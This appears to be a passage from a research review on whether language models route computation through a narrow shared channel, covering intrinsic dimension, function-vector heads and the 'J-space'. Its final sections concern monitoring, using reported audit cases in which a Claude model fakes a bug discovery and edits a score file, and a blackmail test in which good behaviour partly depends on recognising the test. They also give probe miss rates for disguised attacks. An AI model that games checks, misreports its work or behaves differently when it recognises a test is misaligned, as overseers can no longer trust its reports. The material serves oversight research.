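An ablation supports this explanation. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token. The massive activation didn't form, the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, they had to ablate several layers to remove the valley.

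The valley is therefore poor evidence of a narrow channel. Before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, the model rescales each token's vector to a standard length, so the first token's great length can't crowd out the other tokens in the actual computation. If the researchers applied their bound after this rescaling, it would guarantee only that the largest component accounts for at least 0.1% of the total in the example above.

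| | Peak | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Last token of each of 10,000 excerpts | Every token of one prompt |
| Includes the first token | No | Yes |
| Measure | Distances to neighbours | Entropy of singular values |

Both findings can be true, and the best clue to why comes from *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026). The paper uses a measure close to that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the entropy of the eigenvalues, but applies it to the last tokens of 10,000 prompts. The entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell later, much like the estimates from neighbours. So the choice of vectors probably explains most of the contradiction. The first token dominates the measure within a single prompt, whereas the last tokens of many prompts spread out in more directions as the model adds context.

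Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the peak can't be a rise in dimension in the strict mathematical sense. Each layer can stretch distances by only a limited factor, and a map of this kind never raises the dimension of a set. For language models the strict dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary produces isolated points. The estimates can still be useful, since researchers want to know how the points spread out at ordinary distances, not infinitely small ones. But an estimate of twenty doesn't literally mean that the model uses twenty dimensions.

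Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the compression is useful, because simple classifiers work best on vectors from the middle layers. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the vectors separate cleanly by meaning only later, after the entropy has started to rise again. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 in one variant and 92 in another, while the models predicted text at least as well and kept most of their attention sinks. They didn't measure the entropy valley, but it should be much shallower without the huge values, which would mean a model can do without it.

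### How the prompts lower the number

A measured dimension also depends on how much the test prompts vary. Lee and colleagues generated sentences from a fixed template with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each slot. They filled every slot independently in one version, and in others tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices. The nonlinear dimension in the trained models fell as the number of free choices fell. The models were the same each time, so the difference came from the sentences. A test that asks only for the capitals of countries varies little except the country, so it will also produce a low dimension, however complex the model is.

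*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that measured dimension can easily mislead because it depends on how many different words are sampled. In Qwen3 8B, nouns had a much higher measured dimension than prepositions when the 10,000 noun examples contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with about four examples of each, and the preposition examples contained only about 43 different prepositions, with over 200 examples of each. The estimator compared the 64th and 128th neighbours, which were mostly the same word in other sentences for a preposition but had to be other nouns for a noun. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had a higher measured dimension than nouns. The peak in the middle layers survived these checks, so it is probably more than an artifact of vocabulary.

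Averaging over prompts lowers the measured dimension even more reliably. After averaging the activity for each task and subtracting the overall mean, the averages for $n$ tasks can span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. The averages for the 18 tasks used to identify GPT-J's function-vector heads could not have shown more than 17 dimensions, even if the model used thousands. Averaging over 100 independent prompts also cuts the variance between prompts by a factor of 100. Some of that variance is noise, but some reflects information the model needs to answer, such as the country, verb or number in the prompt.

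### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Even a perfect estimate of variance would leave open which directions the model uses. Suppose a later component reads the activation $h$ through a fixed set of weights $w$. If $u_i$ are the principal directions and $\lambda_i$ their variances, the signal it receives has variance

$$\text{Var}(w \cdot h) = \sum_i \lambda_i (w \cdot u_i)^2.$$

Principal component analysis ranks directions by $\lambda_i$ alone, so it can rank a direction that contributes nothing to the component above one that contributes a lot. For example, it would rank a direction with a variance of 1,000 and $w \cdot u_i = 0$, which contributes nothing, above a direction with a variance of 1 and $w \cdot u_i = 10$, which contributes 100.

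*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network used two features equally but represented them very unequally. The network learned two yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new examples. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. This gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and it narrowed when the network was trained on the hard one first. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also confirmed in one case that changing the activity associated with a feature changes the network's answer.

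If language models behave the same way, the top few directions will mostly hold simple and common features, and the harder reasoning may be in the remaining directions. The J-space fits this pattern, since it explains only a small share of the variance but strongly affects multi-step answers.

Variance can also overstate importance. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275. The square of that activation grew about tenfold, yet the model became slightly worse at predicting text. Once a few coordinates dominate a token's vector, making them even larger barely changes the vector after rescaling. Existing models do depend on these massive activations, but the activations' share of the variance doesn't measure how much.

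### Substitutes and counterweights

Researchers can measure the importance of a direction or component directly by ablating it, but models often seem to compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was partial and noisy.

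When two parts of a model can each supply an answer, only removing both reveals that the model was using them. Even a part that looks central because it contributes most of the answer's score can have a substitute that takes over when it is removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in much apparent self-repair, no other component takes over the removed one's job. On this account, a later unit was already cancelling part of the removed component's effect. Suppose a head adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 6, for a net gain of 4. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10. This looks like 60% repair, but nothing else has supplied the answer.

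Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the strength $\lambda$ of the signal instead of only removing it. A counterweight $r$ should follow a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with the same slope $\gamma_r$ whether the signal is strong, weak or reversed. A backup that starts only when the signal disappears would not. On a task that required judging facts, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined across four models followed the line.

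Self-repair has often counted as evidence against bottlenecks, but some of it may come from counterweights, which, unlike backups, don't provide a second route. Still, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of task, and counterweights can't explain every case of redundancy. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, two nearly separate sets of heads can each trigger the antonym task.

### Measurements that could settle it

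A direct test would narrow the channel and check what still works. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments of this kind, which constrain the dimension of a layer while the model processes text. At a chosen layer, a researcher would replace the activation $h$ at every token position with

$$h' = \mu + P_k(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation at that position and $P_k$ keeps only $k$ directions. In a standard transformer, later layers receive nothing except the residual stream, so no information could get round the restriction. Using a separate average for the first token would preserve its massive activations, so that a failure wouldn't just reflect a missing constant. The researcher should choose the $k$ directions by how well they preserve the model's output, because the directions with the most variance may be the wrong ones.

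The answer depends on whether tasks share one set of directions or each use their own. If the same 50 directions at some layer were enough for translation, arithmetic and code, the model would have a narrow shared channel there. If each task needed only 50 directions but together they needed 2,000, there would be no common bottleneck, even though each task would have a low-dimensional summary. Studies that measure one task at a time can't distinguish these cases.

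The converse test removes the 50 directions and keeps everything else. If the model still performs well, the directions are sufficient, but it has substitutes for them.

Even a channel with few dimensions can carry a lot of information, because each dimension can take many distinguishable values. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure capacity more directly, by estimating the entropy of a compressed binary version of the activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, this entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, at longer lengths in deeper layers. This suggests that each layer has limited capacity at a single position. It doesn't show that the model is short of capacity overall, since later tokens can use attention to retrieve information from many earlier positions.

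## Whether shared structure persists with size and training

Most of the experiments described so far examine a single finished model, and many of those models are small by current standards. Small models may reuse the same parts for many tasks because their capacity is limited, while larger ones could use separate parts for each task. But if sharing is what lets a model apply old skills to new tasks, larger and better-trained models should share more. The evidence so far on function-vector heads fits this second possibility, but there is too little evidence on the J-space to decide.

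### Larger models need smaller updates

In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the fine-tuning dimension (the number of adjustable parameters needed to recover most of the benefit of full fine-tuning) across existing models. The table gives their estimates for two tasks, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and judging whether two questions do. The large versions have about three times as many weights as the base versions.

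| Model | Sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The dimension also tended to fall with size across a wider set of models. But RoBERTa-Base needs fewer numbers than the much larger BERT-Large, so how a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its size. These estimates come from a version of random projection that lets each layer scale its own changes. With the plain version, BERT-Large needed more numbers than BERT-Base on the sentence test (2,493 against 1,861), so the method matters too. A controlled test would train one kind of model at many sizes, which Aghajanyan and colleagues considered computationally infeasible.

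Morris and colleagues found the same trend in 2026 with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Their scores for three Qwen2.5 models give the following shares of the gain from full fine-tuning, averaged over six tests.

| Model | Numbers trained | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | 16 | 29% |
| 3B Instruct | 504 | 88% |
| 7B Instruct | 13 | 66% |
| 7B Instruct | 196 | 87% |
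| 7B Math | 196 | 29% |
| 7B Math | 100,352 | 80% |

The larger of the two Instruct models clearly needs fewer numbers. The Math model is as large as the 7B Instruct model but needs far more, perhaps because it had more left to learn (its full gain was 22 points, compared with 15). The scores before training and after full fine-tuning come from another group's runs, so small differences in the shares mean little. Morris and colleagues extrapolate that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of numbers for many tasks.

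Extending the measurement to larger models is awkward. According to *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), random projections work poorly there, so it uses LoRA and counts the trained numbers as

$$\text{params} = 2 \times L \times d \times r,$$

where $L$ is the number of adapted matrices, $d$ the model's width and $r$ the rank. With 224 matrices and a width of 4,096, the smallest possible value is about 1.8 million. A model with twice the width and twice as many matrices has a minimum four times as high. If both models need only rank 1, the larger one will seem to have the higher dimension. These counts therefore can't extend the trend in the tables above.

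A falling fine-tuning dimension is also weak evidence for a narrowing bottleneck. A lower dimension in a larger model suggests that fine-tuning has less to change because the model can already do more of the task. That could be true whether the model's abilities share one channel or use many separate ones.

### Function-vector heads matter more in larger models

The evidence on attention heads is more direct because it comes from removing the heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, the gap in importance between function-vector heads and induction heads widened as models grew.

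However, the function-vector scores of individual heads show no clear trend with model size. They are highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and low in Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest wide heads may explain the high scores. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia has 128 heads of 256 dimensions each, while the 410-million-parameter version has 384 heads of 64. A model with a few wide heads may have to put more of the task information into each one.

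The experiments also can't show whether the bottleneck gets narrower, because Yin and Steinhardt chose a fixed share of heads for every model. They define function-vector heads as the top 2%, which is one head in the smallest Pythia and about 20 in Llama 2 7B. Measuring the width would require finding the smallest set of heads that restores most of the accuracy in each model and comparing the sizes of those sets.

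Still, the result suggests that large models don't use their extra capacity to avoid the shared heads. Larger models had far more alternative heads but lost a lot of accuracy when the function-vector heads were removed. Whether this continues above 7 billion parameters is unknown. Todd and colleagues extracted working function vectors from a 70-billion-parameter model, but that shows the vectors are sufficient to trigger tasks, not that the model depends on them more.

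### The J-space in very small models

Anthropic's evidence for the J-space, the set of activations that combine a few word-linked directions, comes from large production models. In July 2026, an independent researcher ran a version of Anthropic's two-hop test on five much smaller models. The researcher fitted a J-lens to each model using the same 100 texts, then asked each model 90 questions with a hidden intermediate step. For the questions a model got right, the researcher swapped the intermediate for another and checked whether the matching answer became the model's top answer.

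| Model | Parameters | Questions right | Intermediate readable | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 28 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 1.7 billion | 37 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 (49%) |

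The difference between the families is unlikely to be luck. If swaps worked 40% of the time in GPT-2, the chance of 22 failures in a row would be about one in 76,000, assuming the questions are independent. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, since GPT-2 medium got more questions right than the smallest Qwen3. The researcher concludes that modern pretraining matters more than size, but two families aren't enough to separate the effect of pretraining from differences in architecture or in how the models split text into tokens. The counts are also small, and the 38% figure represents only three questions.

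The zeros for GPT-2 may be due to a poorly fitted J-lens, which would give poor directions to swap. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the older logit lens at recovering the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should be its strength, and fitting it to more text didn't help. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the comparison may be unfair to the J-lens. The J-lens also did show the intermediate for 13 of the 22 questions where the swap failed.

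It is also possible that GPT-2 never takes two steps. A model that gets 7 or 15 of 90 questions right may be relying on simple associations between words in the question and the answer, in which case there would be no intermediate result for a swap to change.

As in Nanda's replication on the larger Qwen 3.6 27B, the Qwen3 models may have succeeded by combining associations without taking two steps. The small-model study also didn't compare swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer. Its results show that the J-lens directions can redirect answers in a model of about a billion parameters, but they don't show that reasoning has to pass through those directions.

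One part of Anthropic's account did not hold for any of the five small models. When each model was asked to name an item, the answer appeared in its middle-layer readout beforehand in at most one of 14 trials. In Claude, the same directions are used for both naming and reasoning. If the small-model result holds up, the two uses are separable, and the J-space may become common to more tasks as models improve.

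*J-space, open models* extends the measurements to several other open models, but it is weak evidence because its author, Elie, isn't an expert in the field and says that an AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote nearly all of the text. In Qwen3 1.7B, the J-lens vectors divide the layers into an early block, a long middle one and a short final one, much as in Claude. The vectors for 4,096 common words spread over 200 to 600 effective dimensions in the middle layers. This is compatible with a narrow J-space, because narrowness depends on how few vectors are active together.

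### What develops during pretraining

If a bottleneck helps a model learn many tasks, it should form or strengthen during pretraining. Researchers have tracked three of the relevant measures, which don't all change in the same direction.

The fine-tuning dimension falls as pretraining continues. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily for each task, although the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. Harder tasks had a higher dimension throughout. The target score was 90% of what full fine-tuning could achieve from the same checkpoint, so it rose over time, and later checkpoints reached a higher score with fewer trainable parameters. As with size, this shows that the model has already learned more of what each task needs, but not how many routes it uses.

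Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models and found that function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 of 143,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Induction heads appeared earlier, around step 1,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

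Accuracy on tasks specified by examples started to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so models early in training could do some of these tasks through another mechanism. The ablations show that by the end of training, that mechanism no longer made up for the loss of the function-vector heads. We would expect this pattern if a bottleneck were developing, with many tasks gradually coming to depend on the same few components.

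Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to a better mechanism, which then replaces it. They also consider that the heads may still perform induction among other functions, and score lower on it only because their attention is more varied. They think this explanation fits less well, because removing function-vector heads that show little induction behaviour has a large effect. They propose testing the stepping-stone idea by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

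The reuse of circuit components, by contrast, seems to fall during training. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over a training run of 4 trillion tokens. They counted a component as reused only if it was important for at least 95% of a task's prompts. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and most of the drop came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was between 19 and 26% for identifying which of two people receives something, and below 20% for the other tasks.

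This decline was measured across prompts within the same task, so it doesn't show whether different tasks came to share fewer components as the model learned. The model was also close to guessing on most of the tasks until the last stage of training, and a circuit for a task that a model can't do isn't very meaningful. Early on, the same components may have appeared for every prompt because the model was doing little more than predicting common words.

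The final stage used selected, higher-quality data, and accuracy on the multiple-choice colour questions rose from 38% to 98%. Reuse rose to 30–33% on that task but fell to 7% on the task about two people, where ablating the most widely reused components did little more damage than ablating random ones. A short period of training can apparently change which components a task relies on.

Gurnee and colleagues say in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they don't know when the J-space emerges in pretraining or whether it emerges gradually. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a data release by an individual, covers 24 checkpoints and could help show when the J-space emerges. For each checkpoint, it gives the lens's values for 32 random directions at one layer. These values are enough to show when the lens settles into its final form, but an experiment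 that swaps "spider" for "ant" at each checkpoint would need the directions for those words.

### What post-training changes

Gurnee and colleagues compared a base Claude model, trained only to predict text, with a version post-trained to act as a helpful assistant. The base model already had a J-space and depended on it, so learning to predict text is enough to produce one. Evidence from the small Qwen3 model supports this, since swaps worked at least as often in its base version as in its post-trained version.

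Post-training changed the content of the J-space. In one example, a user says that their pain has gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. While the post-trained model is still processing this sentence, its J-space contains "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. At the same point, the base model's J-space contains "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Both models produce similar replies, so the base model can make the same assessment, but it tends to do so only in its own turn. Nine prompts in which a user mentions a bereavement showed the same difference in timing for words such as "sorry" and "grief".

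The post-trained model also seems to track its own behavior. When it plays a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often rank highly at the start of its reply, but never in the base model on the same transcripts. When researchers made it begin an answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, although the model still argued for that option 88% of the time.

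In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told both models not to think of something while copying a sentence. Both failed, with the forbidden concept appearing in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues treat this as tentative, because the words could be a response to the instruction itself.

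These results suggest that post-training puts new content into an existing channel and that, loosely speaking, the Assistant's perspective takes over more of the J-space's capacity. Because the J-space holds only a few ideas at once, this might leave less room for other content, such as intermediate results. Running the two-hop and memory tests on the model before and after post-training, with and without a message that provokes a strong reaction, would show whether it does.

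### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning, which several studies find changes models less than imitation does. Morris and colleagues cite work finding that its updates are small and relatively sparse, and that it mostly amplifies abilities the base model already has. They attribute this to reward separating useful signal from noise. Over many attempts, features of a solution that lead to correct answers correlate with reward, while accidental ones, such as phrasing, average out. A model that imitates written solutions has no reward to separate the two, so it has to learn the accidental features too.

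The changes may also follow a regular pattern. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied 13 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and ten training algorithms. It found regularities in reinforcement learning that were absent when the same models learned by imitation or from another model's outputs. The researchers used these regularities to speed up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the final reasoning ability.

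Small, regular updates are what we would expect if reinforcement learning mostly adjusts when a model uses existing abilities. They don't imply that those abilities are narrow, and a study of safety training suggests that reasoning isn't. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) considers what happens when an adapter has more rank than its new task needs. In its analysis, the damage to an existing ability follows

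$$\text{damage} \propto \frac{\text{unneeded rank}}{\text{dimension of the existing ability}}.$$

The same excess should therefore do ten times as much damage to an ability that uses 20 dimensions as to one that uses 200. In practice, low-rank safety training worked well on reasoning models but not on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, where it had to preserve instruction following. If the analysis is right, this is indirect evidence that reasoning depends on many dimensions of the weights rather than a narrow subspace.

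### Which findings reach the largest models

Only the J-space findings come from models that were near the frontier when tested, and those models are all from one company.

| Finding | Largest model behind it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dimension falls during pretraining | RoBERTa-Base, about 125 million parameters |
| Component reuse within a task falls during pretraining | OLMo-2-1B, about 1 billion |
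| Function-vector heads develop out of induction heads | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
| Dependence on function-vector heads grows with size | Llama 2, 7 billion |
| A few hundred numbers recover most of the gain on maths | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion |
| Reinforcement learning changes weights in a regular way | 32 billion |
| Function vectors trigger tasks | Llama 2, 70 billion |
| J-space swaps redirect two-hop answers | Claude Opus 4.5, size unpublished |

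Within the Claude family, two-hop swaps worked more often on the two larger models than on the smallest. This is the closest thing to a size trend for large models, but it doesn't establish one, because it covers only three models and their sizes are unknown.

Nearly all of these models are also dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the MLP weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLP blocks in each layer, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Different tasks could then use different experts, so they might no longer share the large MLP core that they share in dense models. But all the experts write to the same residual stream, so tasks could still share directions in it even if they shared fewer components.

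*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, released in July 2026, provides a J-lens for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters and 256 selectable experts per layer. The lens alone doesn't show that Inkling relies on the lens's directions, because the same average can be computed for any transformer. Swap tests on Inkling would be far more informative. But they might fail for a technical reason, since the lens averages over texts that activate different experts and could blur together directions that each matter in only some experts.

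The lenses for both Claude and Inkling come from passages of only 128 tokens, which makes it harder to apply the findings to models whose reasoning can run to many thousands. Elie measured how far a small change to the middle layers keeps affecting later output. With 128-token passages, the effect seemed to level off after about 12 tokens. With 4,096-token passages, it kept shrinking through about 1,500 tokens. If this holds in better-controlled work, a model can't rely on the J-space alone to carry a result through a long solution, and would have to write the result down or retrieve it again from the earlier text.

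## Whether overseers can monitor and steer models through shared directions

A bottleneck would give overseers a small part of the model to monitor. Nobody can list all the ways a model might misbehave, so building a separate detector for each will always leave gaps. But if plans, conclusions and character traits all have to pass through a few readable directions, one monitor there would also catch kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought of, and a change made there would affect all the plans, conclusions and traits. This argument depends on the model being unable to bypass those directions. If it can, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is behaving well, though an alarm is still informative.

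### Unspoken assessments in Claude

The J-lens ranks the words that an activation inclines a model to say. It is suited to monitoring because it needs no labelled examples of misconduct. An auditor can check the list for words that don't fit the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this with sessions from Anthropic's alignment audits.

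In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a kernel bug in a codebase. When it failed, it decided to plant a bug and report it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model's text turned to this plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word in the text suggested deception. In another session, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values.

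The lens can also explain puzzling behaviour that isn't misconduct. An auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model's reply ignored them. The lens readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took the results for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Neel Nanda writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

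These sessions don't show how often "fake" or "panic" comes up in honest work, and a blackmail test suggests that false alarms could be common. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails, its J-space contained "leverage" and a fragment of "blackmail", then "threat" and "survival". It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so a monitor that treated those words as a sign of coming blackmail would have been wrong. The words could reflect a plan, or only the recognition that the emails make blackmail possible, and an overseer can't tell which from the words alone.

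The same readouts also contained "fake" and "fictional", so the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| | Says it is in a test | Attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 71% | 0 of 180 |
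| Test-related directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had no effect, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall in the second group is about one in 10,000, though the runs aren't fully independent because they share six prompts. In the other 167 runs the model still didn't attempt blackmail, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on spotting the test.

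Nanda is less sure what the removal did. It may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may go on to act as if the situation were real. In that case, the directions matter because they control what the model writes, and the experiment reveals less about its silent reasoning. Nanda still expects some real effect. Either way, developers should worry if a model passes a safety test partly because it recognises the test.

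The J-lens also worked on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly as it began its answer, but they almost never did in a normally trained model. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed nothing unusual. The other model secretly catered to what it believed were biases in the reward models used to train it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on neutral prompts such as arithmetic questions, while neither word appeared with the older logit lens. These results are encouraging, but Nanda points out that such training can make a model think constantly about its narrow subject. Misconduct that arises in ordinary training might produce a weaker signal.

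Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful overall, mainly for suggesting explanations that investigators then have to confirm by other means. Nanda predicts many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens contributed nothing to a particular investigation. A big advantage is that the lens takes little compute. Nanda's group computed a rough one for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four prompts. Nanda also sees this kind of tool as a backup to reading a model's written reasoning, since more capable models can do more steps without writing them down.

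### Probes in deployed systems

Developers need to know the error rates of a monitor that runs on every conversation. For such monitors, they use probes trained on labelled examples of one kind of request. These probes need little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

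A system at Anthropic screens for attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, clearing about 99% of what the probe had escalated. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that worked on all eight target questions.

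The probe is useful, but it reads from across the model rather than from one narrow place. In tests on an earlier Claude model, it let about 1.4% of attacks through when it read every layer at once, and it did worse with fewer layers.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give much more detailed error rates for probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier.

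| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
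| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. If 200 tokens out of a million are harmful, they have only 0.02% of the weight in that average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens, then takes the highest of those averages. It is also nonlinear, so its success isn't evidence that one direction represents cyberattacks.

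Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is too high for a probe to be used alone. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then out of a million requests the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 short attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Sending uncertain cases to a second model solves much of this problem. When Kramár and colleagues sent the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. But the second model can't catch attacks that the probe confidently classifies as harmless.

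Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each case hid a malicious instruction in a tool's output, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would follow it. One probe ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one about 92% of the time. But with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, produced 19 to 20%. These figures are only suggestive, because Gao had required in advance at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt.

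Part of the difficulty is that an agent gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is $p$ per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, this is 40%. Setting a threshold also takes more data than researchers often have. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because $0.95^{58}$ is still slightly above 0.05.

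None of these systems needs a bottleneck, since a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. For the same reason, even if a probe detects cyberattacks well, an overseer might not be able to stop the model from helping with them by changing what the probe reads.

### Persona vectors

Reading and steering can come apart in practice. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could flag likely hallucinations before a model began to answer, but steering failed to correct them in all seven models tested. (In models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did.)

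Steering has worked better for character traits. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to make one. A language model is given a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes pairs of instructions, one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both instructions, and researchers average its activations over each answer at a chosen layer. The persona vector $v$ is the average for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it. The simplest truth direction is computed the same way.

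Adding a trait's vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the residual stream at every token strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and weakens it if $\alpha$ is negative. With a vector for "evil", the model gives slightly less ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$ and produces extreme and harmful content at $\alpha = 2.5$. The same vector can be used for monitoring, because its dot product with the activation at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

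Persona vectors can also prevent unwanted changes during fine-tuning. Suppose a dataset contains many flattering answers that would make a model more sycophantic. If researchers add the sycophancy vector to the activations during training, the model can fit those answers without changing its weights in that direction. When they stop adding the vector after training, the model should show much less of the unwanted shift. Researchers can also measure, before training, how far each example would pull the model along the vector.

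However, no single direction controls a model's whole character. The textbook describes a study that made ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Vectors for different traits were nearly perpendicular, so monitoring one trait would miss most changes in another. This is evidence for a set of shared directions rather than one narrow channel.

### The Assistant Axis

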